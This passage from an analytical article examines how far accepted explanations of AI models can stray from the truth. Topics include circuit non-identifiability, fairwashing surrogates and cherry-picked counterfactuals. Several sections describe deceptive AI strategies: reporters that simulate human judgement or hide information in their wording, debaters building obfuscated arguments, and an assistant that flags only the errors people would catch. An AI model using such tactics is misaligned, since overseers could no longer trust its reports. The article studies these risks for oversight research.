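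The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed, an arbitrary starting number for a random choice. Suppose a viewer of the footage would think it 90 per cent likely that the diamond is safe. The reporter uses some digits from the state to answer "stolen" in about one such case in ten. Its answers now vary with the state and remain believable, but they have nothing to do with where the diamond is. If human simulation is much simpler and faster than translation, so is this variant.

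The same caution applies to any test that changes a model's internals and checks whether an explanation changes too. Passing the test shows that the explanation depends on the internals, but that dependence may be meaningless.

Other entrants wanted the reporter's answers to be useful to a second AI system, for example in guessing the predictor's internal signals. A reporter could cheat by hiding information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people can't settle. Restrictions on wording and checks for consistency make this much harder. The Alignment Research Center found a counterexample, but awarded these proposals prizes because the counterexample needed a further pessimistic assumption about how easily a reporter can encode information in a believable story.

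### The best explanation also gets worse

So far the faithful explanation has been available in principle, and the difficulty was getting it. But short accounts of a large model leave something out, and Rao proves a simple version of this, the complexity gap theorem. Let $f$ be the model, $g$ a function offered as its explanation, and $K$ their Kolmogorov complexity. If

$$K(g) < K(f) - c$$

for a constant $c$ that depends only on the programming language, then there is at least one input on which $f$ and $g$ differ. If they agreed everywhere, they would be the same function, and the short program for $g$ would also be a program for $f$. But then $K(f)$ could not exceed $K(g)$.

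The theorem guarantees only that the explanation differs from the model on at least one input. For example, a model might apply a one-line rule to every string of 40 binary digits except a million strings chosen at random, for which it reverses the answer. Listing the exceptions takes more than 20 million bits, but the one-line rule is wrong on only about one string in a million. A model can therefore become much more complex while its best short explanation stays almost perfectly accurate.

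Rao also considers how long an explanation must be to keep its error below a chosen level $\delta$. For a model with $d$ inputs between 0 and 1, whose output changes by at most $L$ times the change in its input, a sufficient length is of the order

$$\left(\frac{L}{\delta}\right)^{d}\log\frac{L}{\delta}$$

The proof divides the input space into small cubes and records one output per cube. With $L=1$ and an allowed error of 0.1, this takes 64 cubes for two inputs and about a trillion for ten. The formula gives a length that is enough for every such model, but many models need far less. For example, a weighted sum of ten inputs has a very short exact description. Rao offers a lower bound that grows similarly, but it cannot hold for every such model, because some have short descriptions.

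If readers accept only explanations of a fixed length and the model becomes less compressible, the best explanation moves further from the truth. Whether the worst accepted explanation does too depends on the acceptance test. For example, a bank might accept any list of five rules that reproduces at least 90 per cent of its model's yes-or-no decisions, and some list might only just pass. The figures below are invented, with errors given as shares of all applicants.

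| Model | Error of the best list | Error of the worst accepted list | Possible disagreement between the two lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 to 0.11 |
| Medium | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| Large | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.19 |

The two lists disagree wherever exactly one of them is wrong. If the worst list contains all the best list's mistakes, the disagreement is the difference between their errors, which falls from 0.09 to 0.01 as the model grows. A dishonest bank using the large model then gains very little by choosing the worst list, but its customers are badly informed either way. If the two lists have no mistakes in common, the disagreement is the sum of their errors, which rises from 0.11 to 0.19. The distance between the best and worst explanations can therefore shrink or grow as the best one gets worse.

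Compared with the full truth, even the worst accepted list is wrong about at most 10 per cent of applicants, because a list with more errors would fail the test. A fixed fidelity test therefore limits the distance for models of any size, as long as distance means error on the same kind of input that the test uses. The test does not limit differences in stated content, or errors for other kinds of applicant, as the postcode and income rules showed.

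Once the best list has an error above 0.10, no list passes. A developer can then write longer explanations, explain a smaller part of the behaviour, or relax the pass mark. Rao shows that explanations of a limited region can be much simpler than explanations of the whole model. Relaxing the pass mark takes the least work, but it lets in worse explanations.

### The cost of finding the right circuit

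A short and faithful explanation may exist without anyone being able to find it. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies this problem for circuits in multi-layer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network that also forms part of the transformers behind language models. A circuit is sufficient if it produces the same output as the whole network when it runs alone. A sufficient circuit is called local if it does this for known inputs and global if it does this for every possible input.

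Finding a local sufficient circuit below a given size has been proved to be NP-complete. A proposed solution to such a problem is quick to check, but every known method for finding one can take time that grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. Trying every subset of only 100 neurons would take about $10^{30}$ trials. The problem remains hard even when the network is shallow. If a standard assumption of computer science is true, no efficient method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one.

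The global version is harder still, since even checking a proposed circuit means ruling out a discrepancy on every possible input, which is usually impractical. The local check is practical, and Adolfi and colleagues use this difference to explain part of what other researchers call interpretability illusions, in which a circuit matches the network on a test dataset but fails elsewhere.

Researchers can quickly find a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break the circuit. They can do this by deleting neurons until the output changes and then putting the last one back. Many of the remaining neurons may be irrelevant. Adolfi and colleagues argue that one of the automated methods they discuss, which deletes components one at a time if the effect is small, is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to find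 minimal ones.

If research budgets grow more slowly than the cost of the search, the circuits people publish for larger models could fall further behind the best available ones. But these proofs concern the hardest networks of a given size. Trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easy, although Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise. Finding the worst accepted circuit may be just as hard, but someone who wants to mislead only needs one that is bad enough.

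### Arguments too long to check

Readers can also fail to find the flaw in an argument when they have all of it. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes experiments on debate, a proposed method of supervision in which two AI systems defend opposing answers and a person judges between them. In the experiments, people played the debaters and argued about physics problems, such as the motion of icebergs. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

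Barnes and Christiano illustrate obfuscated arguments with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose prime factors exist but have never been found. To argue that it has none, a dishonest debater picks some number $X$ and claims that there is no prime factor below $X$ and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but cannot tell which, because that would require information about the factors. A judge might recognise this trick, since factoring is famously hard. But in the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano found no way to distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones.

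To defend an answer, a debater can keep adding claims that sound relevant and would each be true about half the time if the answer were wrong. If ten such claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is about one in a thousand. The debater can then use the false ones to support the wrong answer, without knowing which they are. Random checks rarely help, since a judge who examines 20 steps of a 1,000-step argument has a 2 per cent chance of seeing its single error.

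Honest arguments can be just as long, and a few errors could invalidate them too. A lay judge would also not follow an honest debater's intuitions about icebergs, so the debater may have to give a correct argument that doesn't reflect how she reached her belief.

The problem could grow with capability if stronger models rely more on concepts that people lack. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a computation may be short in a form an AI system can judge but infeasibly long in a form a person can judge. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters could show that such an argument was true by unpacking small parts of it. They now think a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough computing power to verify themselves.

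The debates were about physics, not the inside of a model. An explanation of how a large network reaches a decision would probably also consist of many steps that all have to be right. The difficulty should therefore carry over, but these experiments did not test that.

### Reasons to expect a smaller gap

Larger models might have cleaner internal concepts because they have room to represent unrelated things separately, whereas a network with few units has to use the same unit for several of them. More training data also includes more situations where a concept such as "the camera is blocked" is useful for prediction. If these concepts match human ones, $T$ might stop growing or even fall, and the simplicity argument would favour the translator.

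Christiano and colleagues accept that language models may mostly use human concepts that researchers have not yet found. They think it equally possible that some of the computation is alien and has no short explanation, and that models become harder to understand as they surpass human abilities. Even a network that represented every concept clearly could combine so many of them that no short explanation would cover its behaviour.

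Stronger AI readers could narrow the gap. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on supervising AI systems, argues for using them because people cannot reward a better scientific report if they don't understand the science. For a fixed model, an AI assistant that catches additional errors makes the acceptance test stricter, so the gap can only fall or stay the same. Across model sizes the result is less certain, because each stronger reader faces a stronger model. It depends on whether finding errors gets easier faster than hiding them does. In the RSA example, the model can hide an error even from an equally capable reader, since choosing $X$ takes no effort and refuting the choice requires learning about the factors.

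The assistant is itself a model. If training has turned it into a human simulator, it will report only the errors that people would have noticed anyway, and the test will be no stricter than before.

### Which premises need experiments

The complexity gap theorem and the arithmetic of random checks hold for any kind of model. The hardness results depend on assumptions that most computer scientists accept. It is an empirical question whether trained networks are among the hard cases, and almost everything in the argument about reporters is also empirical.

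To test whether translation gets more complex as the model grows, one could pick a single human concept and find the smallest network that can read it from a small predictor, then repeat the search with larger predictors. For imitation, one could find the smallest network that predicts people's judgements as their assistants become more capable. Both tests would need cases in which people are fooled, because the two reporters give the same answers otherwise, and the experimenters would have to know the truth in those cases. Such cases are easy to set up with a tampered camera, but much harder to set up for facts that only the model has worked out.

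## Counting every explanation that passes the test

Some networks are small enough for a computer to check every possible circuit and count the ones that pass a test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used such networks to find out whether only one explanation passes the usual tests for circuits. They call this property identifiability, a term from statistics.

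### Starting from the place or from the algorithm

A full explanation of this kind consists of an algorithm and the place in the network where each of its steps happens. In one strategy, researchers first locate a circuit that reproduces the network's output, then work out what its neurons compute. They test the circuit by its error, which is 1 minus its fidelity to the full network. Their interpretation of the neurons must also be consistent, meaning that the value a neuron represents must follow from the values its inputs represent.

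The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that carry its intermediate results. Take XOR, a function that is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One algorithm for it is "at least one input is 1, and not both". To test whether a certain neuron carries the "at least one" part, a researcher runs the network on the inputs (1, 0) and records the neuron's activation, then runs it on (0, 0) with the recorded activation in place of the neuron's own. The same swap in the algorithm changes "at least one" from 0 to 1, which changes the answer from 0 to 1, so the network's output should change in the same way if the neuron carries that part. Interchange accuracy is the share of such swaps, over all pairs of inputs, after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

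### 85 circuits for one XOR

The first network that Méloux and colleagues examined computes XOR with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It has 18 connections, so there are only 262,144 sets of connections, or circuits, to consider. They ran each circuit with everything outside it removed, and 85 had an error of zero.

The researchers then looked for every way to read the neurons of these 85 circuits as logic gates. Working from the inputs to the output, they listed every way to split each neuron's activations into a low range and a high range so that the neuron acted as a gate on the values before it. They found 45,543 consistent explanations, an average of 535.8 per circuit. With the other strategy, they tried only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm. These tests therefore don't single out one algorithm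 or one place for it in the network.

Méloux and colleagues then repeated the search in many networks with two hidden layers of equal width. As the width rose from 2 to 5, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation when the search started from circuits, and fewer than 2 per cent did when it started from algorithms. The circuit counts are lower bounds because the researchers skipped every circuit that included more than about 70 per cent of the network.

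Some of this growth is expected, because a larger network has more candidate explanations to search. A network of width 2 has 10 connections and one of width 5 has 40, so the number of sets of connections rises about a billionfold. The median count of accepted explanations rose 24,000-fold, so the test accepted a smaller share of the candidates in the wider network but more of them in total.

Training the network on more tasks has the opposite effect. At a fixed width of 3, the count fell as the researchers trained networks on more logic gates at once, up to four gates, and then showed no clear change. They had guessed that a network with several tasks would use its neurons more efficiently and have less spare capacity for each task. A model that gets bigger and also learns more tasks would therefore be subject to two opposing effects, and these experiments don't show which is stronger in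 a language model.

For a more realistic case, Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. They searched only its last layers and found 3,209 perfect circuits there. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, it can be joined to each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209. But the part they searched is about as small as the XOR network. The result shows that the problem also occurs with real images, but it is little evidence about large layers.

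They warn that their toy networks differ drastically from language models, so the problem might not carry over. They add that anyone who believes it disappears in larger models should show why.

### What the explanations disagree about

The number of accepted explanations doesn't measure how far a misleading one can be from the truth, since a million accepted explanations could all be rewordings of the true one, while a single false one could be as far from it as possible. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and use the same kind of simplification but name different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This definition covers both small and large differences.

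Both sorts occur in another XOR network, whose explanations the paper lists in detail. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four had perfect mappings. The first is "not both, and at least one", and the second is "neither both nor none". These are the same statement and use the same neurons, with 0 and 1 swapped. The other two are also equivalent to each other, and they add an unnecessary step. The four formulas have 12 mappings in total, which differ mostly in which of two interchangeable neurons carries a given step. I would not call any of these explanations misleading.

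The same network has 59 perfect circuits, and one of the smallest has 24 readings that disagree more substantially. In 12 of them, the first neuron computes "not both" and the second computes "neither", while in the other 12 these are swapped. The cut-off values show that both can pass because each neuron's activation has at least three levels and falls as more inputs are 1, so the cut-off can go either below or above the middle level. The better description would be that each neuron tracks how many inputs are 1, but the search could not express this because it allowed only two values per neuron.

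A swap could separate these readings by copying the first neuron's activation from a run with one input at 1 into a run with both at 1. If the neuron computes "neither", its value is 0 in both runs and the output should stay the same. If it computes "not both", its value changes from 0 to 1 and the output should change. Circuit error involves no such intervention, so it cannot be used to distinguish the two readings.

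The count can also move in two directions at once. When Méloux and colleagues added noise to the training inputs, the average number of perfect circuits fell from 52.3 to 28.6, but the total number of readings rose from 107,000 to 285,000. It would make little sense to say that noise made the explanations better or worse on this basis. (They also found several valid explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate.)

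### From pairs of circuits to the gap

Distances between accepted explanations are more useful than counts, because they put a lower bound on the gap even when nobody knows the truth. If two explanations $a$ and $b$ both pass, neither can be further than $G$ from the faithful explanation $e^*$. For any distance that obeys the triangle inequality,

$$d(a,b) \le d(a,e^*) + d(e^*,b) \le 2G$$

so $G$ is at least half the distance between them. A common measure for circuits is one minus the overlap, where the overlap is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either, and it does obey the inequality.

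Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for accepted circuits that share as little as possible. They used GPT-2, an early language model, and the indirect object identification task. The model should prefer "Mary" to "John" after "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They searched for a circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, shared 96 of them, and both got every sentence right.

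The two circuits overlap by 4.1 per cent, which puts them 0.96 apart, so at least one of them is 0.48 or more away from the true circuit, whatever that is. Two ordinary searches with different random starting points gave an overlap of 18.5 per cent, so the typical distance was already large, at about 0.82, and the deliberate search raised it to 0.96.

The two circuits share more of their components, 64.2 per cent, so they mostly connect the same parts in different ways. Some connections also matter far more than others. Twenty circuits from this kind of search had only 11 connections in common, but three of those 11 formed a working circuit with an accuracy of 86.7 per cent. Removing these three from the circuits cut their average accuracy to 52.3 per cent. Chen and colleagues reply that the three are not indispensable, because they could find good circuits without them once they treated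 the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks. For the task as a whole, though, counting every connection equally makes the circuits look more different than they are.

It is also unclear whether the model uses both circuits. Chen and colleagues think that both are active in normal operation. But when they removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46.2 per cent, even though the rest of the model still contained more than nine tenths of the second. Either the second circuit needs the 96 connections it shares with the first, or it works only when the rest of the model is switched off. If it works only then, it would pass the test without describing how the model normally produces its answer.

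They also offer a proof that such pairs exist, which assumes that each connection adds a fixed amount to the output. If the model has $E$ connections, there are $\binom{E}{s}$ circuits with $s$ of them. When this number exceeds the number of outputs that the test can distinguish, two circuits must have outputs that look the same. With $D$ output values in the test and $m$ distinguishable levels for each, this happens if

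$$\binom{E}{s} > m^D$$

The proof counts connections more coarsely than the experiments do, which gives GPT-2 small only 156. With ten levels per value, the argument guarantees a pair of matching circuits only if the test uses at most about 45 output values. It also shows only that the two circuits match each other, and assumes that both match the full model. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem, but the inequality suggests that a test has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of connections to keep ruling out the same kind of coincidence.

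### Different circuits, same computation

Circuits can share few connections and still describe the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models' task was to continue a repeated sequence. After A B C D, some other words and then A B C, the model should predict D. The researchers varied only how common the words were and extracted three circuits for each condition.

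When Makou and colleagues repeated a circuit extraction with words of the same frequency, the circuits overlapped by an average of 79.5 per cent in the smallest model and 38.5 per cent in the largest. Yet a circuit did about as well on another extraction's test sentences as on its own, with a ratio between 0.990 and 1.017. In all but the smallest model, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to achieve nearly all the accuracy of the full circuits. To check the method, the researchers trained small networks to follow two different rules, and the same analysis detected two mechanisms.

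These results depend on a strict test. Many studies count a circuit as successful if it works while every outgoing connection of its components remains active, including those outside the circuit. In the largest model, this looser test raised the accuracy of the connections common to all conditions by 85 percentage points, so a very incomplete circuit would have passed.

### 7,561 defensible answers

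In practice, an analyst rarely sees every accepted circuit. She picks a method and some settings and gets one circuit. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), a single-author preprint, measures how much the resulting claim depends on those choices. Its motive is the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. Such a document is of little use if a second competent analyst would have written an incompatible one.

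Mahale used GPT-2 small and the task with Mary and John. The settings covered seven choices, including the discovery objective, ablation method, evaluation metric and size threshold, and every option came from a published implementation. One objective crashed every time, leaving 15,840 combinations. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these, and the other 7,561 each produced a claim. A fixed program turned each circuit into a claim about which layers dominate and how large the circuit is, for example "late layers, sparse". Mahale registered the plan, including the thresholds for success, before the main run.

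If $n_c$ of the $N$ combinations produce the claim $c$, the share of pairs with different claims is

$$F = 1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

It came to 73.2 per cent, against a maximum of about 89 per cent for the nine claims that occurred. The most common claim, with 41.1 per cent of the combinations, was that early layers dominate a widely distributed circuit. The second most common, with 28.5 per cent, was that late layers dominate a sparse one.

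Mahale says these two claims contradict each other. I think this is too strong for some pairs of circuits, because the circuits range from 10 to 10,000 connections, and a small circuit in the late layers could be part of a large one that lies mostly in the early layers. Differences in circuit size also distort the overlap. The median pair shares only 4 per cent of its connections, but 18 per cent of pairs combine a circuit of 10 connections with one of 10,000. The overlap of such a pair cannot exceed 0.1 per cent, even if the large circuit contains the small one.

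The comparison at equal size is therefore more informative. The table gives the percentage of pairs with different claims for the circuits the methods found and for random sets of connections.

| Comparison | Discovered circuits | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes together | 73.2 | 67.7 |
| Equal size | 27.5 | 42.3 |
| Equal size, with size left out of the claim | 27.1 | 38.2 |

Among circuits of equal size, the discovered ones are more stable than random ones, so the methods detect something about the model. But even when the circuits are the same size, two analysts would disagree about the dominant layers in 27.1 per cent of pairs. This figure is better evidence of incompatible explanations than the headline 73.2 per cent, because one circuit cannot simply be a small part of another of equal size.

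Fixing one setting in advance would not solve the problem. The evaluation metric had the largest effect, but 59.4 per cent of pairs still had different claims when it was fixed. The random seed, which here selects the test sentences, had almost no effect.

It's also debatable whether all 7,561 circuits should count as accepted. A third of them have only 10 connections, and circuits of that size get about half the sentences right, which is no better than guessing if the choice is between two names. A stricter pass mark would remove these circuits and might leave much less disagreement, since all circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same claim.

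To test whether the Pythia circuits are different descriptions of one mechanism, Mahale checked whether pairs of circuits get the same sentences right. They agreed on 60 per cent of sentences, but the kappa statistic, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete, was only 0.015. Kappa stayed below 0.05 at every model size. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

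The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. In the four larger Pythia models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78 to 93 per cent of examples, and their average accuracies ranged from 88 to 96 per cent. Even if their errors were unrelated, two circuits with 88 per cent accuracy would agree in this way on 79 per cent of examples, and two with 96 per cent accuracy would agree on 92 per cent. The Pythia circuits may therefore also fail on different examples. Their shared core is stronger evidence of a common mechanism than their agreement rate, but Mahale has no equivalent test for GPT-2.

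These results all come from one model and one task. A replication on Pythia-160m was planned but had not been run when the preprint appeared in August 2026.

### Does the explanation have to be unique?

One response to these findings is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. On the pragmatic view that Méloux and colleagues describe, an explanation is good enough if it predicts what the model will do and lets people control it. They mention a dispute over a method that looks for an algorithm's variables in a network's activations. Critics argued that the method's interventions can activate normally dormant pathways, so that the explanation misrepresents the mechanism. Defenders replied, in part, that the explanation still predicts the model's behaviour and lets people manipulate it. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different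 terms but make identical predictions.

The pragmatic view measures the distance between two explanations by differences in their predictions and in the effects of interventions, ignoring differences in stated content. By this measure, the rewordings of XOR are at distance zero from each other, and there is no reason to prefer one of them. A test can cover all four of XOR's possible inputs, but a language model has far more inputs than anyone can test. Two explanations that agree on the test sentences may therefore disagree on others, as the income rule and the postcode rule did for the bank.

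The circuits for GPT-2 do not clearly meet the pragmatic standard either. If they fail on different sentences, engineers who use different circuits to predict the model's errors will make different predictions. An engineer monitoring the behaviour would also watch different layers depending on which claim she had read.

A unique explanation requires stricter tests. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation, and they question why one extra neuron should disqualify a completely different account. They see more promise in requiring a justification for what an explanation leaves out, and in combining several kinds of test. It is unknown whether these tests would leave only one explanation, and they consider it possible that no realistic set of criteria would.

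Mahale proposes a compromise for official documents. The provider would list all the defensible settings, run them, and report the share that supports the claim. A claim would be acceptable if that share reached a level fixed in advance, and the loosest level considered was 80 per cent. The regulator would not have to decide which setting is right.

The provider would still choose the vocabulary and could make the claim so vague that it always passes. Agreement can also come from the method. The discovered circuits with 5,000 or more connections all support the same claim, but random circuits of those sizes agree just as completely, because they include parts of every component in the model. An analyst could therefore report complete agreement on such a claim without learning anything about how the model picks the name.

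## Explanations optimised to mislead while still matching the model

The most direct way to measure how far an explanation can stray from the true one is to search for the most misleading explanation that still matches the model closely enough to be accepted. Most researchers who have tried this looked for explanations that make an unfair model look fair. These are convenient to study because anyone who has the model's decisions can calculate how unevenly it treats two groups and compare the result with what the explanation implies.

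### Fairwashing

In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) imagine a company that has to explain its model to a group of people suing it. The company looks for a surrogate model that reproduces most of the original model's decisions about these people but treats groups such as men and women more equally. The researchers call this fairwashing, and they measure unfairness by the statistical parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. If a model predicts a high income for 30 per cent of men and 17 per cent of women, the gap is 0.13.

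Their search goes through short rule lists and gives each one a penalty of

$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{error}+\beta\cdot\text{unfairness}+\lambda K$$

where the error is the share of people on whom the list and the model disagree, $K$ is the number of rules, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are weights. As $\beta$ rises, the lists look fairer and match the model less well.

The models were random forests, large collections of decision trees that vote. One predicted from US census records who earns more than $50,000 a year, and the other predicted from Florida criminal records who will reoffend within two years. For each dataset, Aïvodji and colleagues took several hundred rule lists, kept those with at most half the model's unfairness, and picked the one with the highest fidelity. The census list had a fidelity of 0.908 and an unfairness of 0.058, compared with 0.13 for the model. The Florida list had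 a fidelity of 0.748 and an unfairness of 0.080, compared with 0.17 for the model. The Florida result is weak, because many auditors would reject a surrogate that disagrees with the model on about a quarter of cases.

The two rule lists also differed greatly from the models in how much influence they gave each feature. When the researchers ranked the features by their influence on the predictions, gender came second in the census model but last in its rule list. In the Florida case, race ranked fifth in the model and thirteenth in the list.

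They then looked for explanations of single decisions. For each of 2,634 women whom the census model had turned down, they found a rule list that agreed with the model's decision about her and showed no unfairness among similar people. But each list had to match the model on only one person. A list that turns everybody down would pass that test and treat both groups identically, so this result mainly shows that agreement with a single decision proves little.

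### Fidelity against apparent fairness

A single good rule list doesn't show how much fidelity a company must give up for each reduction in apparent unfairness. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, traced this trade-off. For a surrogate $e$ of a model $b$, they solved

$$\min_e\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(e(x),b(x))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{unf}(e)\le\epsilon$$

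where $\ell$ penalises disagreement with the model and $\epsilon$ is a ceiling on apparent unfairness. They repeated the search for 300 ceilings between 0 and 1 and kept the surrogates that no other surrogate beat on both fidelity and unfairness.

The experiment covered four datasets and four kinds of model: deep neural networks, random forests, AdaBoost and XGBoost. The last two combine many weak models into a strong one. The surrogates were rule lists, decision trees and logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum of features into a probability. The researchers split each dataset into a training set for the model, a suing group for the surrogate and a test set, and averaged the results over ten random splits. They measured unfairness by statistical parity and by three measures that compare the groups only among people with the same outcome, such as those who reoffended.

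The table gives the range of the models' statistical parity gaps. The last column gives the fidelity that logistic regressions stayed above while showing less than half the model's unfairness, on all four measures.

| Dataset | Groups compared | Models' statistical parity gap | Fidelity stayed above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income (US census) | Women and men | 0.16 to 0.17 | 92% |
| Marketing (a Portuguese bank) | Ages 30 to 60 and others | 0.09 to 0.10 | 96% |
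| COMPAS (Florida offenders) | African-American and Caucasian | 0.24 to 0.28 | 81% |
| Default Credit (Taiwanese card users) | Women and men | 0.02 to 0.03 | 90% |

The 90 per cent result for Default Credit is much weaker than it looks. The models there had a gap of at most 3 percentage points, so a surrogate that halved the gap hid no more than 1.5 points. The gap was largest on COMPAS, where hiding it also reduced fidelity the most.

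Aïvodji and colleagues conclude that fairwashing causes no important loss of fidelity compared with an ordinary surrogate. The detailed results in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* support this with one exception. For COMPAS, fidelity was 93 to 94 per cent on three of the measures, almost the same as without a ceiling, but 81 to 84 per cent on the fourth. The fourth is probably statistical parity, which also lowered fidelity the most when the researchers fixed the ceiling at 0.05, to about 73 per cent for COMPAS surrogates.

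A technical detail may explain why surrogates could look fair on the other three measures with so little loss of fidelity to the model. The optimisation pairs each person with the model's prediction instead of the true outcome. If the three measures used those pairs, a surrogate that copied the model perfectly would look perfectly fair on all of them, however unfair the model was. The paper's notation suggests they did but doesn't confirm it. Statistical parity doesn't use outcomes, so its results are safer to rely on.

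### New people, new models and more complex models

A company might tailor its explanation so closely to the people suing it that the explanation no longer matches the model for anyone else. In 2019, Aïvodji and colleagues found that fidelity was slightly lower on new people, and they hoped this might help expose the deception. But in the larger experiment, the surrogates reached similar combinations of fidelity and unfairness on the test set as on the people suing. An auditor who tested a second group would catch the minority of cases where fidelity drops sharply and miss the rest. The test set was a random sample of the same population, so a group with an unusual mix of features could still expose a false rule, as it would for the bank that rejects applicants by postcode.

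Misleading surrogates for one model also matched other models. On the census data, a surrogate with 95 per cent fidelity to a neural network had 93 to 95 per cent fidelity to the other three models. This is unsurprising, because the four models agreed with one another on about 95 per cent of people. On COMPAS, many pairs of models have no result because no surrogate transferred within the ceiling.

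In the published comparison of AdaBoost, neural networks and random forests, the more complex models did not consistently leave more room for deception. The fidelities of their fairwashed surrogates never differed by more than about 4.4 percentage points on the same dataset and measure. Neural networks left the most room on the census and COMPAS data, but AdaBoost did on the other two datasets. Surrogates only had to halve their model's unfairness, so the neural network's surrogates had a looser target on COMPAS, where it was the most unfair of the three models.

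We can learn almost nothing from these differences about the effect of model size, because the researchers tuned each model for accuracy and did not train small and large versions of the same kind of model.

### The Rashomon set as a measure of the gap

All surrogates that match the model about equally well form a Rashomon set. If $e_0$ is a reference surrogate, such as the best one available, and $L$ measures disagreement with the model, the set is

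$$R(\tau)=\{e : L(e)\le(1+\tau)\,L(e_0)\}$$

for some tolerance $\tau$. Aïvodji and colleagues propose to measure the danger of fairwashing by the lowest unfairness in this set. If every member is about as unfair as the model, a company can't choose its way to a clean record. If some members look fair, it can.

This has the same form as $G$. The acceptance test is the limit on disagreement, and the distance is the difference in unfairness between the surrogate and the model. Most concern is about surrogates that make the model look fairer than it is, but $G$ includes errors in both directions. The set may also contain a surrogate that makes the model look less fair than it is, which a plaintiff might prefer if they could choose the explanation.

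For surrogates of a neural network, the range of statistical parity gaps was wider on the census data than on COMPAS. The census surrogates had fidelities of 0.91 to 0.95, and the COMPAS surrogates 0.70 to 0.90. Fairwashing was therefore easier on the census data, which matches the table.

Such a search gives only a lower bound on the largest possible gap, because it may stop too early or get stuck. It also covers one family of explanations at a time, and a rule list might mislead where a logistic regression can't. The optimiser minimises a smooth substitute for disagreement, so it can miss surrogates with higher fidelity. In *Washing The Unwashable* (2022), Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues warn that generating surrogates with different settings, or trying every model in a small family, may give sub-optimal results and takes a lot of computing.

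For statistical parity, a short calculation gives a limit from above. Let $F$ be the surrogate's fidelity and $q$ the smaller group's share of the people. A group's rate of favourable predictions can change by no more than the share of its members on whom surrogate and model disagree. The most efficient way to change the gap is therefore to put all the disagreements in the smaller group, and

$$|\Delta_b-\Delta_e|\le\frac{1-F}{q}$$

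where $\Delta_b$ and $\Delta_e$ are the gaps of model and surrogate. With groups of equal size and a fidelity of 0.95, no surrogate can hide more than 0.10. The formula doesn't contain the size of the model, so the limit is the same for larger models.

On COMPAS, an explanation that halved the neural network's gap of 0.28 would have to disagree with the network on at least 7 per cent of people if the groups were equal in size. The fairwashed logistic regressions disagreed with it on about 16 per cent. A better search might find one closer to 7 per cent, or logistic regression might be too rigid to get closer.

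Like other fidelity tests, the limit does not restrict what an explanation says. For example, a rule can use a close proxy in place of race without changing the statistical parity gap.

### True explanations, selectively chosen

A provider can also mislead without saying anything false, by choosing among the many counterfactual explanations that usually exist for a rejection. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whose bank tells her that she would have got a loan if she had earned 10,000 more and worked two more years. This is true, but she would also have got the loan if she had been a man.

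They call a counterfactual cherry-picked if it isn't the top-ranked candidate under the provider's own criterion. Alice's bank claimed to prefer explanations with fewer changes. The explanation about gender changes one feature, but the bank gave her one that changes two, so it broke its own rule.

But a bank can announce its criterion after it has seen the candidate counterfactuals. In another example, a woman of 30 with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 has five counterfactuals. The one with the fewest changes gives her €3,000 more income and changes her gender to male. If the bank instead ranks them by total distance, with all features on a common scale, that counterfactual scores 1.044. The closest one scores 1.025, and it gives her €1,000 more income, a permanent job and one more year of age, without changing her gender. Distance is a legitimate criterion, so nothing in the bank's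 report would look wrong.

Hinns and colleagues studied whether an outside auditor can detect cherry-picked counterfactuals with full access to the procedure, partial access, or only the explanations. They found that detection was extremely limited in practice. Even with full access, cherry-picking often affected the usual quality scores, which measure how small, sparse and realistic the changes are, less than ordinary variation between counterfactuals did. They therefore recommend standard procedures and reproducible results over attempts to catch cheating afterwards. Under such a procedure, the bank in the second example would have had to commit to a criterion before it saw any candidate counterfactuals.

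### Models altered to produce false explanations

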